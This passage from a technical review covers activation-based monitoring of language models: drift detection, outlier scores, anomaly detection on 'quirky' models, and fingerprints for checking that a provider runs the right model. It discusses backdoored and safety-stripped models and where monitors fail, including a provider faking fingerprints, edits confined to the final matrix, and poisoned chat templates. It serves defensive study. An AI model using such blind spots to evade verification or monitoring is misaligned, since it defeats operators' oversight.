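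To set the threshold, Greco and colleagues drew 10,000 random windows from held-out data, discarded the largest 1% of distances and took the largest that remained.

Researchers tested DriftLens on 17 combinations of data and classifiers for text, images and speech. Most of the transformer classifiers had embeddings with 768 coordinates. In many tests, 5–20% of the examples in a drifted window came from a class that the classifier had never seen. The researchers scored detectors by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on unchanged windows and their accuracy on drifted ones, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score zero.

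| Method | Larger datasets | Smaller datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DriftLens | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| MMD | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 0.55 | 0.40 |

DriftLens did best in 15 of the 17 cases. It also took at most 0.2 seconds per window on a laptop, even with 500,000 reference examples, because it uses only their stored mean and covariance.

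As at Trendyol, the thresholds may explain part of the gap. The other methods came from the software library Alibi Detect, ran with default settings at a 5% significance level, and used training data as the reference. A network can represent its training data differently from new data even without drift. An ordinary two-sample test may raise an alarm over that difference, while the threshold for DriftLens already allows for it. Greco and colleagues didn't test a sliced distance with a threshold set on held-out windows, which would be a useful comparison.

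### The shape of an embedding cloud

Persistent homology measures the shape of a set of points. Its simplest version connects points within a given distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance and records when separate clusters merge. For points at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, the merges happen at distances of 1, 1 and 8. Comparing the merge distances for two windows can reveal that points have become more or less clustered, even if their average hasn't moved.

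Yang's *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* compared eight shape measures with six classical ones, using two text datasets and two embedding models. When Yang rearranged the embeddings without moving their centre, the best shape measure had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD, the best classical method. Classical methods did better when the mix of topics changed, and every method had only moderate success with changes in writing style. The shape measures took 37–45 milliseconds per window.

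The advantage over MMD might disappear with a better bandwidth, because in Kaleche's experiments a kernel test with a suitable bandwidth outperformed persistent homology. The result on rearranged embeddings suggests that random projections could miss this kind of change, because it shows up in the distances between neighbouring points, which slices preserve poorly.

### What operators use

Current monitoring tools mostly use simpler statistics. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), industrial tools for language models typically apply KS tests to continuous measurements and the Population Stability Index to categories. The libraries Alibi Detect and Evidently provide implementations. The index is the sum of (q − p) × ln(q/p) over all categories, where p is a category's share of readings in the reference window and q is its share in the current one. If two categories go from an even split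 to 60% and 40%, the index is about 0.04.

Pullu and colleagues say such tests are popular because they require little computation and their results are easy to report. An operator can see which measurement changed, whereas a shift along a random direction has no obvious meaning.

*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a deployment with hundreds of millions of users that compares structured representations in place of users' text. It scores how well two sets of these representations match and uses shuffling to calibrate the score. Privacy rules can therefore affect the choice of monitor as much as statistical power does. Activations may fall under the same rules, since they encode what users wrote.

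*Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Yang, 2026) also describes a prototype monitoring service that uses random Fourier features. Yang tested them on synthetic 768-dimensional embeddings, using samples of 500. At the standard bandwidth, the test detected both mild and severe drift every time. The false positive rate was between 5% and 8.5% across the bandwidths tried, and each comparison took about half a second.

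This was probably an easy test. The mild drift shifted the mean by 0.5, and if that applied to every coordinate, the total shift had a length of about 13.9. A real change confined to a few coordinates could be much smaller. The experiment shows that the software can run such a test quickly enough for periodic checks, but not how well the test would perform on real traffic.

### Language models' hidden states

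The closest existing work, *SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues, 2026), measures how closely a model's generated text resembles real text, rather than detecting drift. It passes both collections through the same fixed transformer and compares their hidden states using sliced distances.

Their method slices twice, which keeps the tokens of each text together.

1. It projects every token's hidden state onto a random direction.
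2. It sorts the projected values within each text to obtain the text's quantile function.
3. It multiplies this function by a random function and integrates the product, which gives one number per text.
4. It calculates the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the numbers from the two collections.
5. It averages the squared distance over many random choices and takes the square root.

The method detected the replacement of random tokens at the beginning of texts. MAUVE, a widely used score, missed this change when it represented each text by its last hidden state. The method also matched human rankings of generated text more closely than MAUVE did. Averaging a text's hidden states into one vector is simpler, but it loses information about their spread.

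A drift monitor could use the same calculation to compare last month's conversations with this month's. Each conversation would remain a single unit, so a permutation test could shuffle whole conversations. But Kornhardt and colleagues designed the method to evaluate text generators, and their results don't show how often it would raise false alarms on live traffic or how small a drift it could detect. Jacob and colleagues tested their sliced detector on data streams, but these contained images and sensor readings.

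Practical difficulties may help explain the lack of direct tests. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), software that serves language models processes tokens from many requests together and rearranges them at every step. A monitor must therefore match activations to requests before it can group them by conversation. *Undercurrent* provides a library for this task, aimed mainly at probes that check individual requests.

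An alarm about a shift in activations could also prompt operators to check whether those probes still work. Kramár and colleagues found that probes on Gemini's activations perform worse on data unlike their training examples, such as very long or multi-turn conversations. Researchers could test whether random projections are sensitive enough to detect such shifts by recording activations before and after a known drop in a probe's accuracy, then comparing a sliced distance with MMD and DriftLens. All three alarm thresholds should be set on the same unchanged traffic.

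## Can random projections recognise a single unfamiliar input?

Random projections can recognise a single unfamiliar input if its activation lies very far from the reference, but they usually miss an input that is only moderately unusual in a few directions. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates of equal variance, an average over 100 random directions reliably detects an input only if it lies about 41 standard deviations out along some direction. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses the covariance of the activations, reliably detects an input at about 15 standard deviations.

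### Why one input is not a small window

A drift test compares two distributions. A single input has no distribution of its own, only a position relative to the reference. Calculating the sliced Wasserstein distance anyway, with one vector x as the current window, forces every reference vector to move to x. Averaged over all directions, the squared distance of order two is then

SW₂² = (|x − μ|² + total variance)/d,

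where μ is the reference mean. The total variance is the same for every input, so this score depends only on the distance from the mean, which can be misleading. If the reference values are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, an input of 6 is unlike all of them, but it equals the mean and gets the lowest possible score.

In *Sliced-Wasserstein Distance-based Data Selection*, Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2025) compare two copies of a dataset, one without the suspect point and the other without a randomly chosen point. They repeat this with different random points and label the suspect point an outlier if the sliced Wasserstein distance between the copies is large often enough. They prove that the ordinary Wasserstein distance of order one between the copies equals the distance between the two removed points divided by N − 1, where N is the number of points in the dataset. The method therefore finds points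 far from most of the data but, as they acknowledge, can miss points that are unusual only compared with their neighbours.

The operator can set a threshold for any score by calculating that score for m trusted inputs kept out of the reference. The p-value of a new input is (k + 1)/(m + 1), where k is the number of these trusted inputs that score at least as high. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 trusted inputs, and still gives about 1,000 false alarms a day on a service that receives a million inputs a day.

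### Density along random directions

*Loda* (Pevný, 2016) introduced a detector that checks whether an input lands in a sparsely filled part of each random projection. *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values* (2018) describes the procedure and uses 100 projections.

1. Choose √d coordinates at random, give them weights from a standard normal distribution, and set the other weights to zero.
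2. Project the reference vectors onto the resulting direction w and build a histogram of the values.
3. Repeat for L directions, which gives L density estimates p₁, …, p_L.
4. Score a new input x by its average negative log density:

LODA(x) = −(1/L) Σ log p_l(w_l · x).

An input of 6 in the example above would fall in an empty bin and get a high score. Empty bins need a small positive density, because the logarithm of zero would make the score infinite.

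LODA's very sparse projections can miss an input that is unusual in only a few coordinates. *GLAD* (2018) points out that LODA weights all projections equally, although some may not separate anomalies well. An extension learns better weights from an analyst's labels, but this requires examples of anomalies.

LODA can also update its histograms as data arrive. According to *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), LODA can add each input to the histograms immediately after scoring it, or wait until it has scored a whole window. Waiting stops a burst of strange inputs from making later ones in the same window look normal.

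### The worst direction

Outlyingness uses the direction in which the input looks most unusual:

O(x) = max over θ of |θ · x − median(θ · X)| / MAD(θ · X).

X is the set of reference vectors, and MAD is the median absolute deviation from the median, multiplied by 1.48 so that it equals the standard deviation for normal data. Projection depth is 1/(1 + O(x)), so it is near 1 for central points and near 0 for outliers.

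Suppose the reference has two normal coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the input is (1.5, −1.5). Each coordinate is ordinary on its own, but two coordinates this far apart are rare in the reference.

| Direction | Projected input | Standard deviation of slice | Standard deviations from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | −1.5 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
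| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.3 | 1.33 | 0.2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.34 | 0 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 2.12 | 0.45 | 4.7 |

The input is within two standard deviations of the centre along about 60% of all directions. Its outlyingness is 4.7 and its projection depth is 0.17. About 1 in 77,000 ordinary inputs has an outlyingness this high. If we instead score inputs by averaging the squared number of standard deviations from the centre over all directions, about 1 in 130 ordinary inputs scores as high. This average is nearly the same as LODA's score with dense directions when the slices are normally distributed.

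The exact maximum over all directions is not useful in high dimensions. If there are no more reference vectors than coordinates, then for almost every new input, some direction gives all the reference vectors the same projection and the new input a different one. The denominator, which measures the spread of the reference projections, is zero in that direction, so the input's outlyingness is infinite. A monitor can instead take the largest value over L random directions, but these are unlikely to include one close to the direction in which the input is most outlying.

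### Comparison with the Mahalanobis distance

If the mean and standard deviation replace the median and MAD, the maximum over all directions has an exact formula:

max over θ of |θ · (x − μ)| / √(θᵀΣθ) = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)).

The right-hand side is the Mahalanobis distance, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference. It gives the value for the worst direction without a search. In the two-coordinate example, it is 4.7.

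The next table again uses 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. It gives the displacement, in one unknown direction, that each score detects 80% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. For comparison, the first row gives the displacement that can be detected at the same rates when the direction is known.

| Score | Displacement needed |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the known direction | 2.8 |
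| Mahalanobis distance with the true covariance | 15 |
| Average squared projection, 100 random directions | 41 |
| Largest projection, 100 random directions | 66 |

Taking the largest projection was better in two dimensions but is worse here, because even the best of 100 random directions keeps very little of the displacement.

With equal variances, averaging over all directions would match the Mahalanobis distance. They would differ if 64 directions had a variance of 63 and the rest a variance of 1, as in the earlier example of uneven variance. Using the average, an input would have to be displaced by about 42 standard deviations in a low-variance direction to be recognised as unfamiliar, but only about 6 in a high-variance one. Using the Mahalanobis distance, it would have to be displaced by 15 in either.

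These figures apply only if the operator knows the covariance. As with whitening, estimating it takes more reference vectors than coordinates. Even with 8,192 vectors for 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance of an ordinary new input averages about twice that of the vectors used for the estimate, so a threshold based on those vectors would be far too low. A projection score needs only a histogram or a standard deviation for each slice, which a few hundred vectors can provide, but it is less sensitive in directions where activations normally vary little.

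A more accurate covariance estimate doesn't always improve detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) gradually replaced the covariance of an image classifier's features with the identity matrix, which treats every direction equally. The modified covariance described the training data less accurately, but detection of unfamiliar images improved at every step. With the identity matrix, the score is the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean, which random projections can approximate. Das and Chaudhari also treat the magnitude of an embedding, on its own, as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

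### Language models with a hidden quirk

Experiments on "quirky" language models test whether activations reveal that a model is answering a question in an unusual way. The results show what a monitor can find in activations, but none of the detectors uses random projections, so how well those would work remains untested here.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They used a probe to reduce each layer's activation to a single number, combined the numbers from all layers, and calculated the Mahalanobis distance from Alice's easy questions. The covariance is easy to estimate because there is only one number per layer.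 This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95.

A detector could succeed at this task by flagging any prompt that doesn't contain "Alice". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted data contained four of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data contained other names and the hardest quarter. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection on only one task and often made it much worse.

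The experiments tested Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, geography, science questions, sentiment and logical inference. The table gives the average AUC of several detectors. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours. Attribution estimates how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, affects the answer.

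| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe for common misconceptions | 0.64 | Not reported |
| Sensitivity to rephrasing | 0.51 | Not reported |

These averages would be too low for checking every input. If normal and anomalous scores both followed normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.82 would catch only about 15% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate.

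The averages also hide large differences between tasks. This table averages over detectors instead.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Some of the failures have simple explanations. Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, science and logical inference questions, so there was little to detect. In the science data, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so even normal test questions differed from the trusted ones. But the detectors also did little better than guessing on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the quirk.

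Changing the detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor on activations, and at 0.60 with that of the local outlier factor on attributions. Attributions occasionally gave a weak signal where activations gave none, but simply combining the two did not improve the results.

Performance depended strongly on how far apart the normal and quirky activations were, which Johnston and colleagues measured by dividing the squared distance between the two means by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The displacement of 15 standard deviations in the 4,096-coordinate example corresponds to a ratio of 0.056, which fits this pattern. A displacement of 41 corresponds to 0.41, so 100 random directions would probably miss some anomalies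 that these detectors caught. This comparison is rough because real activations have uneven variances.

### From one input to a window

If every input in a window has the same displacement, averaging their activations keeps the displacement and reduces the noise. With n inputs and a precisely estimated reference mean, the smallest displacement the monitor can detect falls from 15 standard deviations to 15/√n, which is about 4.8 for 10 inputs and 1.5 for 100.

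A window can also help identify individual anomalies. Johnston and colleagues tested quantum entropy, a method that uses all the test inputs but not their labels. It whitens the inputs using the trusted covariance, finds the direction with the most excess variance, and gives extra weight to each input's distance along it. Its average AUC was 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, compared with 0.82 and 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance. Anomalies were common in the test data, so they could influence the direction. A single anomaly among thousands of ordinary inputs would have much less influence.

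Using a window introduces a different problem, because a short window rarely contains everything in the reference. Viehmann (2021), in *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances*, addresses this by matching the window to only part of the reference. For M current vectors Y_j and N reference vectors X_i, matching a fraction M/N of the reference gives

W^p = min over π of (1/M) Σ |Y_j − X_π(j)|^p,

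where π assigns a different reference vector to each current vector. With one input, this is the distance to its nearest neighbour in the reference. When M = N, it is the ordinary Wasserstein distance.

For the reference values 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, a window of 10, 11 and 12 has a partial distance of zero, while the ordinary order-one distance is 5. A single input of 6 has a partial distance of 4, so the method detects that it lies in the gap between 2 and 10. The method can use each reference vector only once, so it can also respond to a frozen camera. If the camera sends the same picture 50 times, the method must match the copies to 50 different reference pictures, most of which are not close to the repeated one.

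Viehmann tested the method on photographs, using 32 features from a neural network, a reference set of 1,000 images and windows of 50. Some windows contained only one class of object, which counted as normal, and Viehmann blurred images to simulate drift. The ordinary Wasserstein distance and MMD raised many false alarms on the one-class windows. Partial Wasserstein matching raised fewer but often missed mild blur. It did worse with windows of 20 and better with windows of 100. A partial version of MMD detected drift well, tolerated one-class windows and depended less on window size.

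Bar-Shalom and colleagues use a window of the classifier's confidence scores. Their method sets ten confidence thresholds on trusted images and calculates a lower bound on the share of images that should exceed each one. It then adds up how far the shares in a new window fall below these bounds. The table shows how the AUC changes with window size for ResNet50, an image classifier, averaged over several kinds of shift. The last row shows the results of a t-test on ordinary single-input confidence scores.

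| Method | 10 images | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bounds | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| KS tests on classifier outputs | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| t-test on single-input confidence | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The window size needed depends on the shift. All three methods in the table perfectly detected a collection of naturally misleading photographs with 10 images. For images zoomed out to 90% of their size, the confidence bounds had an AUC of 0.70 with 10 images and 1.00 with 1,000. The confidence bounds detect only falls in confidence, so they would miss a shift that made the classifier wrongly confident.

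### Unusual features or unfamiliar inputs?

Li and colleagues object that detectors based on a model's features can only tell whether those features are unusual, not whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. The two can differ because a network may ignore exactly what makes an input new.

In one experiment, a classifier was trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. It had learned to tell cats from vehicles, which doesn't require telling cats from dogs, so the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of only 0.537. Random projections of the same features would have the same problem, because a projection can't restore information that the network has discarded.

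Even when the features contain a difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, irrelevant dimensions can hide it. Across four image models, selecting the principal components that best revealed a particular kind of unfamiliar image raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best components for one kind could worsen detection of others, so the operator can't choose them without knowing what to look for. Random directions don't solve this problem, because they spread their weight over relevant and irrelevant dimensions alike.

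Li and colleagues also argue that a perfect model of the training data would not be enough to recognise a new input. The probability that an input is new depends on how likely it is under the new distribution compared with the old one. If familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and new ones follow one centred on 2, values of 2 and −2 are equally unusual among familiar data, but only 2 is likely to be new.

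A monitor can arguably be useful without answering this question. Li and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution detection from outlier detection, which looks for inputs that differ greatly from the rest, including rare ones from the training distribution. An operator who wants to send unusual inputs for human review needs only outlier detection. This justifies acting on an alarm, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that an input is familiar, since an unfamiliar input can produce ordinary activations.

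The objection also seems to apply to language models, even though they learn far more features than a classifier with three classes. Li and colleagues found that larger image models trained on more data separated familiar from unfamiliar images better, but the improvement was slow. Even for the largest model they tested, they estimated that no detector based on its features could reach an AUC of 0.95 on a difficult set of unfamiliar images. Llama's results on city populations and sentiment also show that activation-based detectors can miss a change in how a capable language model answers.

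## Can projected activations show that the wrong model is running?

A verifier with a trusted copy of the right model can use projected activations to detect that a provider is running the wrong one, often from a few tokens. The method reliably detects 4-bit quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. There is much less evidence on whether it detects fine-tuned or secretly edited models. Matching activations also don't prove that the right model wrote the text.

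The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's reply through the trusted copy and compares the two sets of activations token by token. Any difference must come from rounding or from a change in the computation. Checking a reply is faster than generating it because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this typically gives three to five times the throughput.

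### Why projection preserves the difference

Sending whole activations would take too much bandwidth. An activation with 4,096 coordinates at two bytes each would take about 8 kilobytes per token. Random projection reduces each activation to a few numbers while approximately preserving the distances between activations.

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved the underlying result in 1984. In a common modern form, their lemma covers any N points in d dimensions and any error ε between 0 and 1. If

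k ≥ 4 ln N/(ε²/2 − ε³/3),

then some linear map f into k dimensions satisfies

(1 − ε)|x − y|² ≤ |f(x) − f(y)|² ≤ (1 + ε)|x − y|²

for every pair of points x and y. A random projection multiplied by √(d/k) does this with high probability if k is slightly larger. The original dimension d doesn't appear in the condition. For 1,000 points and an error of 50%, k = 332 is enough whether the points have 4,096 coordinates or a million.

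A verifier can use far fewer numbers because it needs only one distance per token instead of the distances between all pairs. With k = 32 and d = 4,096, the squared distance typically varies by about 25% from one random projection to another, so the distance itself varies by about 12%.

Suppose rounding typically moves an activation by a distance of 1, and quantization moves it by 5. Projecting onto 32 perpendicular directions multiplies both distances by about √(32/4,096) ≈ 0.088, which gives 0.088 for rounding and 0.44 for quantization. The quantization distance is still five times the rounding distance, so the verifier can easily tell them apart.

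The lemma also applies to drift detection, but the distances it preserves there contain very little of the signal. If 4,096 independent coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary inputs are typically about 90.51 apart. Moving the mean of one window by 1 raises the typical distance between inputs from different windows to only 90.52. Almost all of that distance comes from variation among the inputs, which is why a random slice dilutes a shift in the mean. Comparing activations for the same text removes this variation before the projection.

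### Activation-DiFR step by step

Karvonen and colleagues call their version Activation-DiFR.

1. The provider and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same matrix P. Its k rows are perpendicular unit vectors.
2. While generating the reply, the provider multiplies the activation a at each token by P and sends the k resulting numbers, called a fingerprint.
3. The verifier runs the same text through the trusted copy and projects its own activation â with the same matrix.
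4. The verifier calculates the distance |Pa − Pâ| for each token.
5. It limits extreme distances to a high percentile of those seen on honest hardware, then averages over a batch of tokens.
6. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold calibrated on honest hardware.

Calibration determines which differences count as harmless. Rounding errors vary with the type of GPU, the software, and how many other requests the server is processing. The verifier therefore records the distances that several acceptable setups produce and sets the threshold above their normal range.

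Deciding which changes are acceptable can be difficult. For one model, switching to a different software library changed the choice of tokens about as much as compressing the attention cache did. Karvonen and colleagues considered this difference too large to treat as noise and left that library out of their main results for the model. For everyday use, they suggest a simpler calibration in which the verifier introduces the largest change it would tolerate and measures the resulting distances.

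### How many tokens does it take?

The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer, in nine configurations:

- one reference configuration with 16-bit weights
- four honest variations, with different GPUs, numbers of GPUs or software
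- four incorrect configurations, with 4-bit weights, an 8-bit attention cache, a wrong sampling temperature or a wrong random seed for sampling.

The attention cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Compressing this cache from 16 to 8 bits is a subtler change than quantizing the weights to 4 bits.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The "low-alarm AUC" covers only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1% and is scaled so that guessing still scores 0.5.

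| Tokens | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, low-alarm AUC | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, low-alarm AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.666 | 0.921 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The headline result, an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, is for detecting 4-bit weights, and AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds. A verifier that can tolerate only a few false alarms needs about four tokens to detect 4-bit weights and 16 or more to detect the compressed cache. On Llama 3.1 8B, about four tokens were enough to detect the compressed cache with k = 8.

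The low-alarm figures are also more trustworthy. A wrong sampling seed doesn't change the activations for a given text, so Activation-DiFR shouldn't be able to detect it. Yet on Qwen3-30B-A3B, its ordinary AUC from one token was 0.85, while its low-alarm AUC was 0.51. The ordinary AUC was probably high because the honest data came from several kinds of GPU while each incorrect configuration ran on only one, so a classifier could partly learn to recognise the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues describe this problem for other scores in the same experiments.

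These are also tests of known faults. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each incorrect configuration on half of the tokens and tested it on the other half. A verifier looking for an unknown fault would have to set its threshold using only data from honest runs.

### Comparison with TOPLOC

TOPLOC, an earlier method, also compares activations with those of a trusted copy, but it selects coordinates instead of mixing them. For each token it checks, it encodes the 128 largest values in the final layer and their positions as a polynomial, which takes less space than listing them. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on computers contributed by many participants, used TOPLOC to check the machines that generated training data for its INTELLECT-2 model.

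The largest values contribute most to the length of the vector, but a change spread over thousands of smaller coordinates may barely affect them. A random projection includes every coordinate. TOPLOC also uses one threshold for all models, which Karvonen and colleagues say is too coarse to detect quantization. They calibrated both methods for each model in their comparison, so the threshold doesn't explain the difference in results.

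The next table shows how many bytes per token each method needs to detect the 8-bit cache at a given low-alarm AUC. The trusted copy runs on an H200 GPU, and the provider uses either an H200 or an older A100.

| Model and provider's GPU | Target AUC | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 0.999 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, H200 | 0.9999 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 | 0.999 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
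| Qwen3-30B-A3B, H200 | 0.9999 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 0.999 | 7.25 | 32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 | 0.9999 | 30 | 54 |

The provider can send less than one byte per token on average because it sends fingerprints for only some tokens. At 0.375 bytes per token, it sends 12 one-byte numbers for every 32 tokens. Activation-DiFR needs about half as many bytes as TOPLOC when the provider and verifier use the same type of GPU. Using different GPUs increases the bytes needed for both methods, and this increase is much larger than the gap between the methods, so a provider that wants to send less data should try to match the verifier's hardware.

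*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) criticises TOPLOC for checking only the final layer. In the paper's tests, TOPLOC detected 82.6% of attacks overall but missed some that added noise to early layers, made small edits to the weights or swapped words in the prompt. In the paper's own method, the provider commits to activations throughout the model and the verifier checks selected layers. This method detected 96.0% of attacks, and the verifier didn't need a GPU.

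These percentages need some caution because the same comparison gives a 0% detection rate for checking the complete final activations, a method that Baser and colleagues describe as a high-accuracy upper bound. The criticism of final-layer checks is also less serious than it sounds. The model chooses its next token from the final activation, so an attack that barely changes this activation also barely changes the next-token probabilities. It may still change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, or have a larger effect on other prompts.

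### What a matching fingerprint doesn't prove

A matching fingerprint shows that the right model would produce these activations when reading the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write a reply by hand, run the right model over it and send matching fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues describe a match as proof that the activations can be reconstructed, not that the generation was authentic.

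They argue that this cheat has little economic appeal, because the provider still has to load and run the right model. But reading a finished reply takes less computation time than generating it. Suppose generating a reply takes 1 unit of time with the right model and 0.25 with a cheaper one. At three to five times the throughput, running the right model over the finished reply takes another 0.2 to 0.33 units. The total is 0.45 to 0.58 units, so cheating could still save about half the computation time.

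To detect this cheat, a verifier must check how the provider chose each token. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) acknowledges that the original TOPLOC could not detect altered sampling or arbitrary text fed into the model. TOPLOC's second version makes the random numbers used for sampling reproducible, so a verifier can estimate which tokens an honest provider would have chosen. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining activation fingerprints with a similar test of the tokens.

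Fingerprints also miss changes to the parts of the model that run after the provider records the activation. For example, if someone edits only the final matrix that turns activations into token scores, every fingerprint still matches.

Fingerprints also do not show that the trusted copy is safe. If an attacker planted a backdoor before the verifier obtained its copy, both models contain the backdoor and their activations match. The same applies to the files that accompany a model. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) lists an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and hides malicious instructions in the chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. A verifier that had copied the infected template would not notice the attack, but one with its own clean template probably would, because it would process a different prompt from the provider's.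 The paper also lists attacks that become active only after quantization.

### Fine-tuned and edited weights

Karvonen and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models. In principle, the paired comparison should detect most fine-tuning, because changing the weights changes the activations on almost any text. But the change must be large enough to stand out from rounding.

For example, suppose rounding again moves an activation by 1, and a small edit moves it by 0.5 in an unrelated direction. The total distance is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12, an increase of 12%. If machines running the correct model always gave an average distance close to 1, the verifier could detect the edit by averaging over enough tokens. But if that average varied by 20% between types of GPU, more tokens wouldn't help unless the verifier knew which type the provider was using.

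The trusted copy should also use the same numerical precision as the provider. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tests models that behave normally at full precision but become malicious when quantized to 4 bits. A token-based DiFR test that used a full-precision copy as its reference also flagged honest 4-bit models. Calibrating the test against an honest 4-bit model removed these false alarms, and it still detected every malicious model. The experiment used tokens, but the same problem would affect activations, because the effect of quantization could hide the smaller effect of an edit.

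*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) looks for edits that remove or weaken a model's safety training. The method runs 16 pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts through a model, such as requests to build an explosive and a birdhouse. It finds the direction between the average activations for the harmful and harmless prompts, then measures how many standard deviations separate the two groups along it. An optional second check compares this direction with the one in a trusted model. The table gives three examples, where a similarity of 1 means the direction has not changed.

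| Modified model | Separation | Similarity to trusted direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal direction removed | 3.33 | 0.30 | Detected |
| Gemma 2 9B, refusal direction removed | 4.54 | 0.84 | Detected only with a trusted model |
| DarkIdol, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | Largely unchanged | Missed |

The first check alone, which requires a separation above 3.5, correctly classified 10 of 14 models in cross-validation. The Gemma detection is puzzling because its similarity of 0.84 would pass the stated cutoff of 0.8. It may depend on the second check's limit on how much the separation can change. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) gives a clearer example of why a reference helps. Messenger's fixed threshold missed an edited 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a comparison with a trusted model detected it.

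A paired test on harmful prompts should detect DarkIdol, which complied with 97% of harmful requests, although it would not reveal what the change does. If a model answers a request that the original refuses, its token scores must differ from the original's at some point in the reply. Unless someone edited only the final matrix, its final activations must differ there too. Messenger concludes that probing activations can't detect this kind of change, but the method examines one direction per concept in a middle layer, so that conclusion is too broad for a paired comparison.

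Detecting the wrong model is harder when fine-tuning is expected, because the verifier has no exact copy of the new model. *SilentCall* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to make hidden tool calls when they encounter a trigger. It compares their activations on 500 ordinary prompts with those of a harmless model trained the same way but without the poisoned data. The activations clearly separated the poisoned model from the harmless one at 8 billion parameters, but only barely at 4 billion. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model would rarely have such a harmless model to compare it with.

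Methods for proving ownership have the opposite aim, since their fingerprints should survive fine-tuning. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these methods can't rely on similar activations either. They compared seven independently trained models using a common similarity measure that doesn't require matching coordinates. After bias correction, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, above the 0.5 that an earlier method treated as the limit for unrelated models. A verifier should therefore compare activations coordinate by coordinate, or through the same projection, rather than only check that two models organise information similarly.

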